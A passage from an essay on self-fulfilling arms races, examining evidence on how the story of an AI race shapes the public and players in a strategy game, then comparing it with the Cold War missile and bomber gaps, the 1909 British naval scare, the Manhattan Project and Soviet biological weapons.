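The nationalist article made no significant difference to either answer. Support for military investment was 49 per cent among people who read no article and 48 per cent among those who read the nationalist one. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, a figure that seems to describe the average score on a scale from −2 to 2. The change looks smaller in the answers printed in Appendix B, where agreement fell from 49 to 46 per cent and disagreement rose from 14 to 20 per cent. The article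 quoting Hawking contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents but had no such effect. Perhaps the Musk article's mention of a world war caused the effect, or perhaps one result out of six stood out by chance.

The failure of the nationalist article does not show that talk of a race has little influence. Every respondent, including those in the group without an article, first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning and that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in it. The statement about military investment then raised the prospect of falling behind China. Because every group read about a race, the experiment shows that an article urging America to win added little for people who had just read that one was under way, but it did not measure how that initial information affected them.

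The public does not set the pace of AI development, so we would learn more from experiments on officials or executives, but there seem to be none on the race narrative. Researchers can reach such people. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), for example, surveyed local American policymakers in 2022 and 2023 about the effects and regulation of AI, though a survey cannot show what would change their opinions.

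The experiment in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) gave employers information about the automation of certain occupations. Plans to adopt AI rose by 9.4 percentage points, from about 71 per cent, but the experiment found no matching change in the vacancies employers later posted. The information had nothing to do with competitors, but a story about a race might likewise change what executives say they intend without changing what they do. That possibility is some reason for caution about what a framing experiment on executives would prove.

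### Playing the parts of governments and companies

Researchers also use role-playing games to study decisions they cannot observe directly. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Four teams play two governments, typically the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams divide their research effort and choose other actions, such as spying on a rival or negotiating a treaty, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

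In the games, companies almost always ended up racing when research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments that AI safety was important but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced kind of AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. States that were behind sometimes used military force to stop a rival's deployment. Teams struggled to reach agreements and often broke them in secret. However, games tended to go better when players paused development before anyone had built the most advanced systems.

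It is hard to say how much of this came from the players. The designers gave the teams conditions for victory and set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. They also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, to impress on players how quickly things might change. The three facilitators had helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and wrote up the findings. They had standard written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory and reports to clients for the rest.

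Many of the players had probably heard about an AI race long before they played. At least 39 of the games included people who were working in AI development or governance or training to do so, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. There were no comparison games in which nobody mentioned a race, or in which the rules didn't reward winning, so the influence of the story can't be separated from that of the rules.

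The games give some evidence of how people in the West imagine China. All took place in Europe or the United States, except one in Singapore and eight played remotely. Facilitators noticed that many players were more comfortable portraying Western organisations than Chinese ones. Yet players generally made the Chinese government at least as careful about safety as the American one, and the companies more irresponsible than either government. So racing in these games did not depend on seeing China as reckless.

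### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

Many Americans think China is already ahead in AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, three times the share who thought the United States was. Another 18 per cent thought the two were about equal, and a third were not sure.

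This impression already appeared in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, where 53 per cent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46 per cent of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. Zhang and Dafoe cited a 2018 estimate by Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI, that China had only about half of America's AI capability. They warned that exaggerating China's strength could increase tension.

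Americans can believe that China leads in AI without caring a great deal about it. Pew found that 43 per cent of Americans considered it extremely or very important for their country to be the world leader in AI, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give one of the top two answers (54 per cent against 34), and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

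RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) shows more enthusiasm for American leadership than Pew's survey does, but the difference depends mostly on which answers count as support. In RAND's survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 per cent gave it a 10. Pew's total is 77 per cent if "somewhat important" answers are included. The two surveys used different questions and scales, so comparing them does not show that enthusiasm for leading has fallen.

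Americans also favour regulating AI. In an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might mean losing the lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In the firm's March 2025 poll, a majority had also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports another poll that found more support for AI safeguards than for the view that it is important to lead China in technology. That poll deserves less weight because the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations worried about AI, commissioned it.

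The preference for safety extends beyond America. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They asked each person to choose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals that varied at random in three ways: whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first.

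The results from the US and China, the two supposed racers, are less encouraging for joint restraint. Americans clearly favoured safety, but in China the preference was too small to be statistically significant. People in most of the other countries preferred international to national rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety. These groups most resemble the people who run companies and governments, so public opinion may be a poor guide to how decision-makers would respond to a race. The proposals also did not mention falling behind a rival, and the preference for safety might weaken if they did.

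People can want both leadership and strict rules without contradiction. Most surveys ask about the two separately, so respondents can support both without saying what they would give up. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, answers about military investment and about cooperation with China had a correlation of only −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. Among those who read the article quoting Musk, the correlation was −0.12 (Appendix C), so even a warning about world war led few people to see the policies as alternatives.

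People may also want their country to lead for reasons that have little to do with beating China. RAND found that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important but were no more worried about China taking the lead. Its researchers suggest that many Americans see leadership mainly as a way to benefit from a promising technology. Someone with that aim might reasonably think that safe products are part of leading, or that regulation would do little to hold the country back.

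The Change Research poll did ask voters to choose between regulating AI and keeping the lead over China, and most chose regulation. They may think that coming second would be tolerable, or they may doubt that regulation would give China the lead, since the question described this only as a possibility. Either view would give them less reason to race than the race narrative suggests. But none of these surveys shows whether thinking that China is ahead makes people want to go faster, because none changed that belief and observed the result.

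### The missing experiment

An experiment could randomly vary what players believe about a rival's speed while keeping the payoffs the same. It would work best with the payoffs of an assurance game. Players would make several choices without seeing their rival's true position. Beforehand, the researchers would tell some players that most people in an earlier session had raced, and tell others that most had been careful. The researchers could avoid lying by describing a different session to each group. A third group would hear nothing about other players or a race. Zhang and Dafoe's experiment lacked this comparison group.

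Every player's rival would come from the same pool of people who had received no report, so any extra racing by players who had read the alarming report would be a response to the report rather than to a more aggressive rival. Before each choice, the researchers could ask players how likely they thought their rival was to race, to see whether the report changed expectations and whether expectations changed behaviour. They could then show the rivals some of those choices and observe whether the rivals sped up too. At the end, they could ask the players who had read the alarming report whether they thought their rival had meant to race from the start. If many said yes when the rival had only reacted to them, the experiment would have reproduced all of Merton's mechanism.

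A second version with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would serve as a check, since beliefs about the rival should matter much less there. If the alarming report increased racing only in the assurance game, that would be good evidence that belief can start races that incentives alone would not. If it made no difference in either version, the case for a self-fulfilling race would be weaker. Officials and executives would make better participants than an online panel, though they would be harder to recruit and small cash prizes would probably mean little to them. Partway through, the researchers could tell some players that the alarming report had described other people and that their own rival had begun cautiously. If those pairs kept racing, it would show that a race can outlast the mistake that started it.

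## The missile gap

In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had only a handful of the long-range missiles they had feared for four years. The episode resembles an experiment in which players discover partway through that their rival began cautiously, though it is a much messier test because the Soviet Union was a real military threat and its missiles worked. Enough of the record is now public to check each of the four links.

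### Counting missiles nobody could see

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. An ICBM could carry a nuclear warhead to an American city, and there was no defence against it once it was in flight. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review that Howard Stoertz wrote in 1968, traces the official estimates that followed. In December 1957 analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the number in place at 10 to 25, which they later lowered again. At a forum for the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan said the true figure was four.

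Kaplan explained that the number of Soviet ICBMs mattered so much because several hundred might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack, leaving too few to strike back. Four ICBMs were not enough for such an attack.

American analysts learned a good deal about Soviet missile tests from radar, intercepted signals and photographs taken by U-2 spy planes, but they knew almost nothing about how many missiles the Soviets were making or where they were putting them. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the CIA's estimates, admitted in a draft briefing of February 1961 that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers but felt the threat was too serious to leave them out. So they based their estimates on what Soviet industry could probably build and how valuable they thought ICBMs would be to Moscow. They also made it a rule not to treat a lack of firm evidence of deployment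 as proof that there was none.

The rule was reasonable, since the U-2 had never photographed most of the places where missiles might be. But under it, a search that found no missiles could hardly lower the estimate. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the affair, Bird and Bird point out that analysts had to prove a negative, which required full coverage of every possible site. The Corona spy satellites, which first worked in August 1960, eventually provided that coverage. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing.

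The larger mistake was about Soviet intentions. According to the CIA review, analysts concluded in 1961 that Moscow had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of its first, cumbersome ICBMs while it worked on better ones. Their earlier estimates had assumed a large, steady build-up. Kaplan thinks they were also reluctant to accept a very low number because nearly everyone in American intelligence believed the Soviet aim was a disarming first strike, which would be impossible with a dozen missiles. He noted that after CIA analysts disproved an earlier fear of 500 Soviet bombers, the same figure reappeared as a forecast of missiles.

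British analysts worked from raw intelligence very similar to the Americans', some of it perhaps identical, but came closer to the truth about Soviet ICBMs, largely because they made different assumptions. They were not simply better analysts, since for most of the period they did relatively badly on the shorter-range missiles that could reach Britain. But their record suggests that the American conclusion was not the only one the evidence allowed.

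### From secret estimates to an election issue

The estimates were secret, so most Americans learned of the gap from leaks, speeches and newspapers. In the summer of 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop forecast that by 1963 the Soviets would have 2,000 ICBMs and the United States 130. John F. Kennedy raised the issue in his Senate campaign that year and in his 1960 presidential campaign.

Khrushchev encouraged American belief in a missile gap by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. That June, in a paper assessing Soviet statements about missiles, two CIA analysts accepted as fact that mass production had begun. Khrushchev may have known how well the bluff was working. The historian John Prados told an audience at the JFK Library that Soviet intelligence had recruited William Whalen, an American army officer with access to the estimates.

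The armed services had a stake in the estimates, because the size of the Soviet threat affected their shares of the defence budget. Bird and Bird report that in 1960 the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the CIA's own figure as 150. Self-interest could explain why the Air Force's number was the highest, but not why even the lowest number was about twelve times too high. That looks more like an honest mistake that all of them shared.

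The missile gap therefore shows the first link, from story to belief. CIA analysts took a Soviet boast as fact, and voters and most members of Congress had no other evidence. But the story was partly true. Stoertz thought the estimates had contributed to the alarm without causing it, and he put more weight on the real Soviet successes of 1957. President Eisenhower doubted the more frightening forecasts, though he could not disprove them.

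### What the two presidents ordered

Eisenhower's government still responded quickly to Sputnik. It started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird, and put money into science and student aid. In December 1957 it offered medium-range missiles to its NATO allies, some of which ended up in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. In February 1958 Eisenhower approved the Corona satellites, which would eventually settle whether there was a missile gap.

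By the time Eisenhower left office in January 1961, his administration had authorised 19 Polaris submarines, each carrying 16 missiles, and set a goal for mid-1964 of 540 Minuteman missiles, a new ICBM kept in underground silos. These figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, part of the State Department's official history.

Kennedy moved to expand US missile forces almost immediately. In early February his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, reported that the Pentagon would get five Polaris submarines ten months sooner than planned. On 20 February McNamara recommended about $2 billion more for defence, including enough to double the capacity for making Minuteman missiles. The same month, a newspaper article apparently based on a briefing by McNamara reported that the missile gap was unlikely to appear. So the new administration began the build-up before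 it had firm figures, even though its defence secretary already doubted that there would be a gap.

The larger decision came after the estimate was corrected. In September 1961, the month of the estimate of 10 to 25 launchers, McNamara set out his plans for long-range nuclear forces in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. He wanted 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles by mid-1967, and the United States had that many that year. The total was almost twice Eisenhower's goal of 844 missiles of the two types. This comparison somewhat exaggerates Kennedy's effect, because Eisenhower's goals were for earlier dates and a different successor might have raised them too.

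Kennedy's advisers took the new intelligence into account. Carl Kaysen, an economist on the National Security Council staff, analyzed McNamara's figures with the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen recalled concluding that the figures were at least twice as high as necessary. He thought five or six hundred ICBMs and half to two thirds of the submarines would have been enough, partly because the United States now knew of far fewer Soviet missiles to target.

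Much of the argument was about when to stop buying missiles. Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon analyst, wanted to continue until each additional missile would do little extra damage, a point he called the flat of the curve. Kaysen answered that the curve never became completely flat, so somebody still had to choose where to stop. The disagreement was partly a real one about strategy. McNamara wanted to be able to hit Soviet forces as well as cities, to limit the damage in a war and protect America's allies. Even so, *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reports that most of the advisers who had reviewed the plan thought its forces exceeded what they could justify on purely military grounds. Kennedy followed McNamara's recommendations.

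### Why the build-up outlasted the mistake

Kaysen later said the reasons were political, because McNamara had to consider what Kennedy and other Democrats had said during the campaign and what the Air Force wanted. The Air Force had not accepted the lower estimates and was asking for far more missiles, perhaps as many as 10,000 by Kaysen's recollection. From the Pentagon's perspective, McNamara was holding the numbers down, since in the 1963 budget alone the Air Force proposed 600 additional Minuteman missiles and he proposed 100.

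The best evidence for this explanation is that the official reasons for the missiles changed each year while the planned number hardly did. A 1963 comment published by the Office of the Historian, evidently by Kaysen, compared three years of Pentagon plans. In 1961 the Pentagon justified its missiles mainly as a way to destroy Soviet forces, in 1962 as a way to limit damage to America if deterrence failed, and in 1963 as a way to guarantee the destruction of Soviet society after any attack. The planned number of long-range missiles went from 1,987 in the first plan to 1,972 in the third, although the list of Soviet targets shrank from 1,775 to 1,540. Kaysen thought the figures might be the lowest that McNamara believed the services would accept.

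Kaysen also questioned how the Pentagon used pessimistic assumptions. The plan then called for 1,200 Minuteman missiles. Under expected conditions, cutting them to 950 would reduce the share of the Soviet population that America could kill from 71 to 68 per cent. The case for the larger number depended on six things all turning out as badly as the evidence allowed, such as stronger Soviet defences and less reliable American missiles. Even if each had an even chance of going badly, the chance of all six doing so was 1 in 64. Yet Kaysen did not press for a cut, because the saving in the next budget would have been small and he did not want to give an opening to "Goldwaterism", named after the hawkish Republican senator Barry Goldwater. In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, told President Johnson that the need for more than 950 was questionable (*Memorandum from Gordon to President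 Johnson, December 9*). The United States stopped at 1,000 missiles.

McNamara gave a different explanation in the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). He argued that planners have to assume "a worst plausible case". In 1961 the Soviets had few ICBMs but could have built many, and the United States insured itself against that possibility because nobody in Washington knew whether they would. McNamara conceded that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. On this account a belief still drove the build-up, but it was now the belief that the Soviets might soon race ahead, rather than that they were already far ahead.

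The two explanations are compatible, and neither rules out the original story. Kennedy made his campaign promises because of the supposed missile gap. The November memorandum warned that it might take a major effort to change a "fairly widespread national attitude" that security required ever more missiles. Politicians can therefore keep acting on a false belief for some time after they have stopped holding it, if their voters still hold it. The second link, from belief to conduct, is shown for the rush after Sputnik, though that rush was partly a reaction to real Soviet advances. How much the belief affected the final size of the missile force is disputed, because McNamara also had strategic reasons and the Air Force would probably have asked for more missiles anyway.

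### Moscow's reply

In the November memorandum, Kennedy's advisers raised the possibility that a build-up well beyond what America needed to retaliate against cities would lead Moscow to a major increase "which they otherwise might not do". They said they could not analyse the question with any confidence, and suggested presenting the budget to stress the slowing rate of growth. McNamara shared some of this worry. According to a *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor*, he rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union partly because Moscow would find it intolerable and an arms race might follow.

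By then Washington had made the American lead public. On 21 October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the American forces left after a surprise attack would be at least as powerful as those the Soviets could use to launch one. The speech corrected the public story of a missile gap, but it also showed Khrushchev that the Americans had seen through his bluff. Two days later the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, accused Gilpatric of threatening the Soviet Union with force. Revealing the true balance may let the leading government relax, but it also gives the weaker one a new reason to hurry.

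In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba, within range of much of the United States. Roger Hilsman, then head of intelligence at the State Department, later argued that the Soviets wanted a quick way to make up for the weakness that Washington had just exposed. In his memoirs Khrushchev gave the defence of Cuba against invasion as his main reason, but added that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power. He also resented the missiles that America had placed in Turkey after Sputnik. If these motives mattered, the American deployment helped to provoke the Soviet one. But Khrushchev might have wanted to protect Cuba even without the missile gap, since the United States had backed an invasion there in 1961.

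The longer Soviet build-up is harder to explain. Timothy Naftali, a historian who has worked with Russian records, told the JFK Library audience that in late 1959 Khrushchev thought the country was spending too much on its military. He decided to cut conventional forces and invest in strategic missiles that would take years to develop. Naftali said the Soviets were "making a decision to be behind", and they bluffed to hide that they were behind. He said they did not seek the ability to strike first and feared an American attack.

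These records support half of the case for a self-fulfilling prophecy. At the height of the American alarm, the Soviets were deploying missiles far more slowly than Americans feared. But they had already decided to rely on missiles. Two new types, the SS-7 and SS-8, were in development before Kennedy took office and in service in some numbers by 1963. The Soviets would almost certainly have built them whatever Washington did.

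The SS-9 and SS-11 missiles, which made up most of the later build-up, are more likely to have been a response. Soviet leaders approved them in 1962 and 1963, after Kennedy's increases and the Gilpatric speech. American intelligence may have noticed a change even earlier, since the Office of the Historian's *List of Documents* includes a CIA report of January 1962 entitled "New Emphasis on Strengthening Soviet Strategic Missile Capabilities". The timing is consistent with a reaction, but also with other causes, such as the arrival of cheaper and more practical missiles. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

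McNamara had no doubt that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. In the 1967 speech he argued that Soviet planners must have feared that the American build-up would eventually allow a first strike, although Washington had no such intention. He called the general pattern an "action-reaction phenomenon" and used it to explain why the United States had held back from a full missile defence. The University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* quotes him as saying that the Soviets would be "strongly motivated" to build enough missiles to overcome such a defence. He had made a similar case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit that June. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as "bemused".

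McNamara's account deserves some caution because he was inferring Soviet motives from the outside and using the argument to resist pressure for a large missile defence. Soviet witnesses give it partial support. Time's *Arms Control Another Missile Gap* cites Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on America, in support of the view that Moscow wanted parity so as not to negotiate from weakness. But Arbatov was speaking for a government that had a strong interest in presenting its build-up as defensive. Former Soviet officials whom John Hines and colleagues interviewed after the Cold War, for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), described another pressure, from arms factories politically powerful enough to deliver more weapons than the armed forces had requested.

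Even if the Soviets were responding to American missiles, they may not have been responding to the extra ones that the missile gap produced. With only 600 Minuteman missiles, the United States would still have been far ahead in the early 1960s and might have frightened Moscow just as much. Kaysen, who had wanted far fewer missiles in 1961, thought by 1963 that adding or cutting 250 would probably not affect the Soviets much unless Washington told them about a cut. The third link, from American conduct to Soviet response, is disputed.

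### Wohlstetter's objection

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, attacked the idea of a spiral in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared American defence secretaries' annual forecasts with the numbers of missiles the Soviets later deployed. After the missile gap, the forecasts were usually too low, and so were most of the high ends of their ranges. If exaggerated fears had been driving the race, officials should have kept overestimating. He also pointed out that American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had fallen since the early 1960s, when a spiral should have pushed it up.

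Documents from the Kennedy years support both observations. In 1961 the Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to have 1,400 missile launchers of all ranges in 1967. Two years later, according to the table in Kaysen's comment, it expected only 1,342 in 1969. So American forecasts were falling shortly before the largest Soviet build-up of the decade. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, from 1963, shows spending on strategic offensive forces also falling, from $9.11 billion in fiscal 1962 to $5.33 billion in the plan for fiscal 1965, a cut of about 40 per cent.

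The budget figures are weaker evidence than they seem. As Kennedy's advisers explained in November 1961, a government buys a missile once and keeps it until it is obsolete, so spending on missiles can fall while the force is still growing. If a scare had caused a single large purchase, one would expect a burst of orders in 1961 followed by years of smaller budgets.

The underestimates after 1962 also do not undo the overestimates before it. Analysts embarrassed by the missile gap may have overcorrected. The United States could have made one large mistake, built too much because of it and then stopped, while the Soviets took most of the decade to catch up. That would be a slow reaction with one step on each side, which is much less than the endless spiral people often mean by an arms race. Wohlstetter's evidence against an endless spiral is strong. *From the Archive* (2021), a reprinted essay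 on the Cold War, similarly dismisses arms race theory of the "simple (and incorrect) action-reaction kind", which critics of missile defence had relied on between 1968 and 1970.

The Soviets kept building ICBMs after catching up with America's 1,054. If they had wanted only to match the American force, they might have stopped there. By then, however, the United States was fitting many of its missiles with several warheads each, so the number of missiles understated what the Soviets had to match.

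### A prophecy that defeated itself

Americans withdrew the claim of a missile gap before most of the new Soviet missiles existed. The episode was therefore not a complete self-fulfilling prophecy, in which they would have taken the Soviet build-up as proof that they had been right all along. On a White House tape, McNamara told Kennedy that the gap was a myth created by "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon", and Kennedy joked that he had helped spread it.

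Americans who believed the Soviets were ahead in missiles ordered more of their own, which made the claim even less true in the years it covered. The same response can make a belief that the rival is racing come true, because a country that builds more weapons to regain the lead may give its rival a reason to speed up.

The broader fear that Moscow wanted superiority revived when Soviet forces grew. Time reported intelligence experts' warnings that the Soviets would eventually overtake the United States in nuclear warheads, and called this an updated version of the 1960 worry. The experts were pointing to real Soviet missiles, some of which may have been built in response to American ones. But there is little sign that they thought the new missiles proved the forecasts of 1957 to 1960 right, so the fourth link is unsupported for the missile gap itself.

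## Other arms races against misjudged rivals

### The bomber gap

Shortly before the missile gap, Americans made a similar mistake about Soviet aircraft. At an air display in 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, and Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. The planes, M-4s that NATO called Bisons, seemed nearly as capable as the American B-52. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official history of these estimates, explains that 20 planes in the air implied up to 40 in all, since some are always under repair.

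In March 1956 American intelligence agencies estimated that by mid-1959 the Soviet Union would have about 400 Bison and 300 turboprop Bear bombers. Soviet factories built fewer than 100 Bisons altogether, and the air force kept about 100 Bears in service. The analysts admitted that their evidence was fragmentary and that they were partly guessing what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They also mentioned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did.

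The alarm sped up American plans. TIME reported that in 1955 the Air Force secretary announced a 35 per cent acceleration in the B-52 schedule, to provide 500 heavy bombers by 1958 instead of 1959. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, then raised the production goal from 17 B-52s a month to 20. Yet according to *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*, a newspaper report from June 1956, Wilson called the Senate's attempt to add $1.16 billion to the Air Force budget "phony" and said the Bison was vastly inferior to the B-52.

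The United States soon learned that it had overestimated the Soviet bomber force. In July 1956, U-2 photographs of nine Soviet long-range bomber bases showed no Bisons, which helped the White House refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s. The following year Wilson said that intelligence estimates of Soviet production had been too high, and he cut the monthly B-52 production goal to 15, lower than it was before he raised it. According to TIME's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*, he also reasoned that a slower schedule would leave the Air Force with fewer old models when improved ones arrived. Boeing still built 744 B-52s in all.

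Official forecasts of Soviet bombers fell as well. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son and aide, compares the estimates made in 1957 and 1958. The number of heavy bombers and tankers the Soviets were expected to have in 1960 fell from 400–600 to 100–200. By 1958, Americans feared Soviet missiles instead.

There is little sign that the extra B-52s changed Soviet plans. The CIA history suggests that the Soviets were never satisfied with the Bison, and they had turned to missiles by the late 1950s. Being far behind in bombers may have encouraged that shift, but they were already far behind before the scare began.

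### The British naval scare of 1909

A false alarm can also start from accurate information. In late 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, learned that Germany had promised contracts for two battleships months before the official date, and that shipyards were already collecting materials. The ships were dreadnoughts, a new type that had made older battleships obsolete. The British had expected Germany to have no more than 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18. If Germany also finished its ships early, it might have 17, or even 21.

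Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the reports about the contracts were true. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, admitted this to the German parliament in March 1909. But neither ship entered service early, and by the spring of 1912 Germany had only ten dreadnoughts.

The Admiralty overestimated how fast Germany could build dreadnoughts because it judged by German factories and purchases. British visitors had seen the arms manufacturer Krupp expanding its gun works. Trevor Dawson, a director of the British arms firm Vickers, reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, which is used in guns and armour, for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year. The director of naval intelligence concluded that Germany might finish a dreadnought in little more than two years. German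 shipyards took 36 to 40 months, because the navy kept changing designs and armour plate arrived late. Surviving papers contain little evidence that the Admiralty knew of either problem.

In August 1908, the Admiralty probably heard an innocent explanation for why Germany was starting ships early. Philip Dumas, who was leaving his post as naval attaché in Berlin, later wrote that he had told his superiors that month that the main reason was to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. Ten days after meeting him, Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, mentioned slack work in German dockyards in a letter, which supports Dumas's account. When Tirpitz gave a similar reason the following March, along with a wish to get a better price, the Admiralty did not believe that the ships would take the usual time to build.

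The politician David Lloyd George dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", and some historians have suspected the Admiralty of exaggerating the threat to get money. Seligmann argues that naval leaders were sincere, since they said the same things in private letters and threatened to resign. Naval leaders were wary of one informant, H. H. Mulliner, because his firm made naval guns and would profit from British orders. They were less wary of Dawson, a former naval officer, although Vickers stood to profit too.

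Britain ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. The government proposed four for 1909, with four more if needed, and confirmed the second four that July. UK Parliament's *Shipbuilding naval policy* records that Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, based much of his case for the second four on new Italian and Austrian programmes. He also complained that Britain had held back for three years as an example to others, laying down eight large armoured ships while Germany laid down eleven. Germany had not responded with similar restraint, which is evidence against the idea that mutual fear alone drove the rivalry.

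The scare sped up a real race that had already begun. Germany did not obviously respond to the eight British ships. A 1908 law had committed it to four large ships a year until 1911, and it kept to that schedule. It added more in 1912, but by then the two countries had also clashed over Morocco. When the forecast for 1912 turned out to be wrong, Britain had already paid for most of its extra ships, and it was glad to have them when war came in 1914.

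### The German atomic bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the American atomic programme. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, knew that German chemists had been the first to split the uranium atom. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter warning that Germany might build a bomb and urging support for American research. Roosevelt approved a full atomic programme in October 1941, after British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible.

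The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time. Germany had a nuclear project and excellent physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. But in 1942 its leaders decided that a bomb would take too long and use materials and workers needed elsewhere. German scientists continued small-scale research while the Americans expanded their project to an industrial scale.

The Allies learned this in stages. They sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, to follow the advancing armies and find out what Germany had achieved. According to HistoryNet, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a collection of papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 that included letters to or from Heisenberg. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Goudsmit later pointed out, in a passage that appears in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government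 arsenal, September 1944*, that this was eight months before the first American test.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had joined the project to deter Hitler, left Los Alamos that December, when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he tried to explain why others with the same motive stayed. Most often they told him they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no moral qualms about it.

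Rotblat could not try to change their minds, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons. The chief had a file accusing Rotblat of spying, though he conceded that it was worthless. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. Rotblat also recalled that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

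*The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein describing a gradual shift in the Manhattan Project's aim, from deterring Germany to striking Japan first. This shift makes the project a less simple example of a programme outliving its purpose. By 1944 it could continue without the belief that had started it, because the United States was still at war and a weapon that might end the war was attractive whatever the Germans had done.

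Germany never responded to the American programme, but the Soviet Union did. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Soviet spies were reporting the same thing. Moscow began a small programme and greatly expanded it after Hiroshima. The American project, started for fear of Germany, thus helped to start a Soviet one. However, the Soviets were responding to a real bomb, and would probably have wanted one as soon as anybody showed it was possible.

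### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In the 1970s the Soviets misjudged a rival. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stock. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Many of them believed that the Americans were cheating too.

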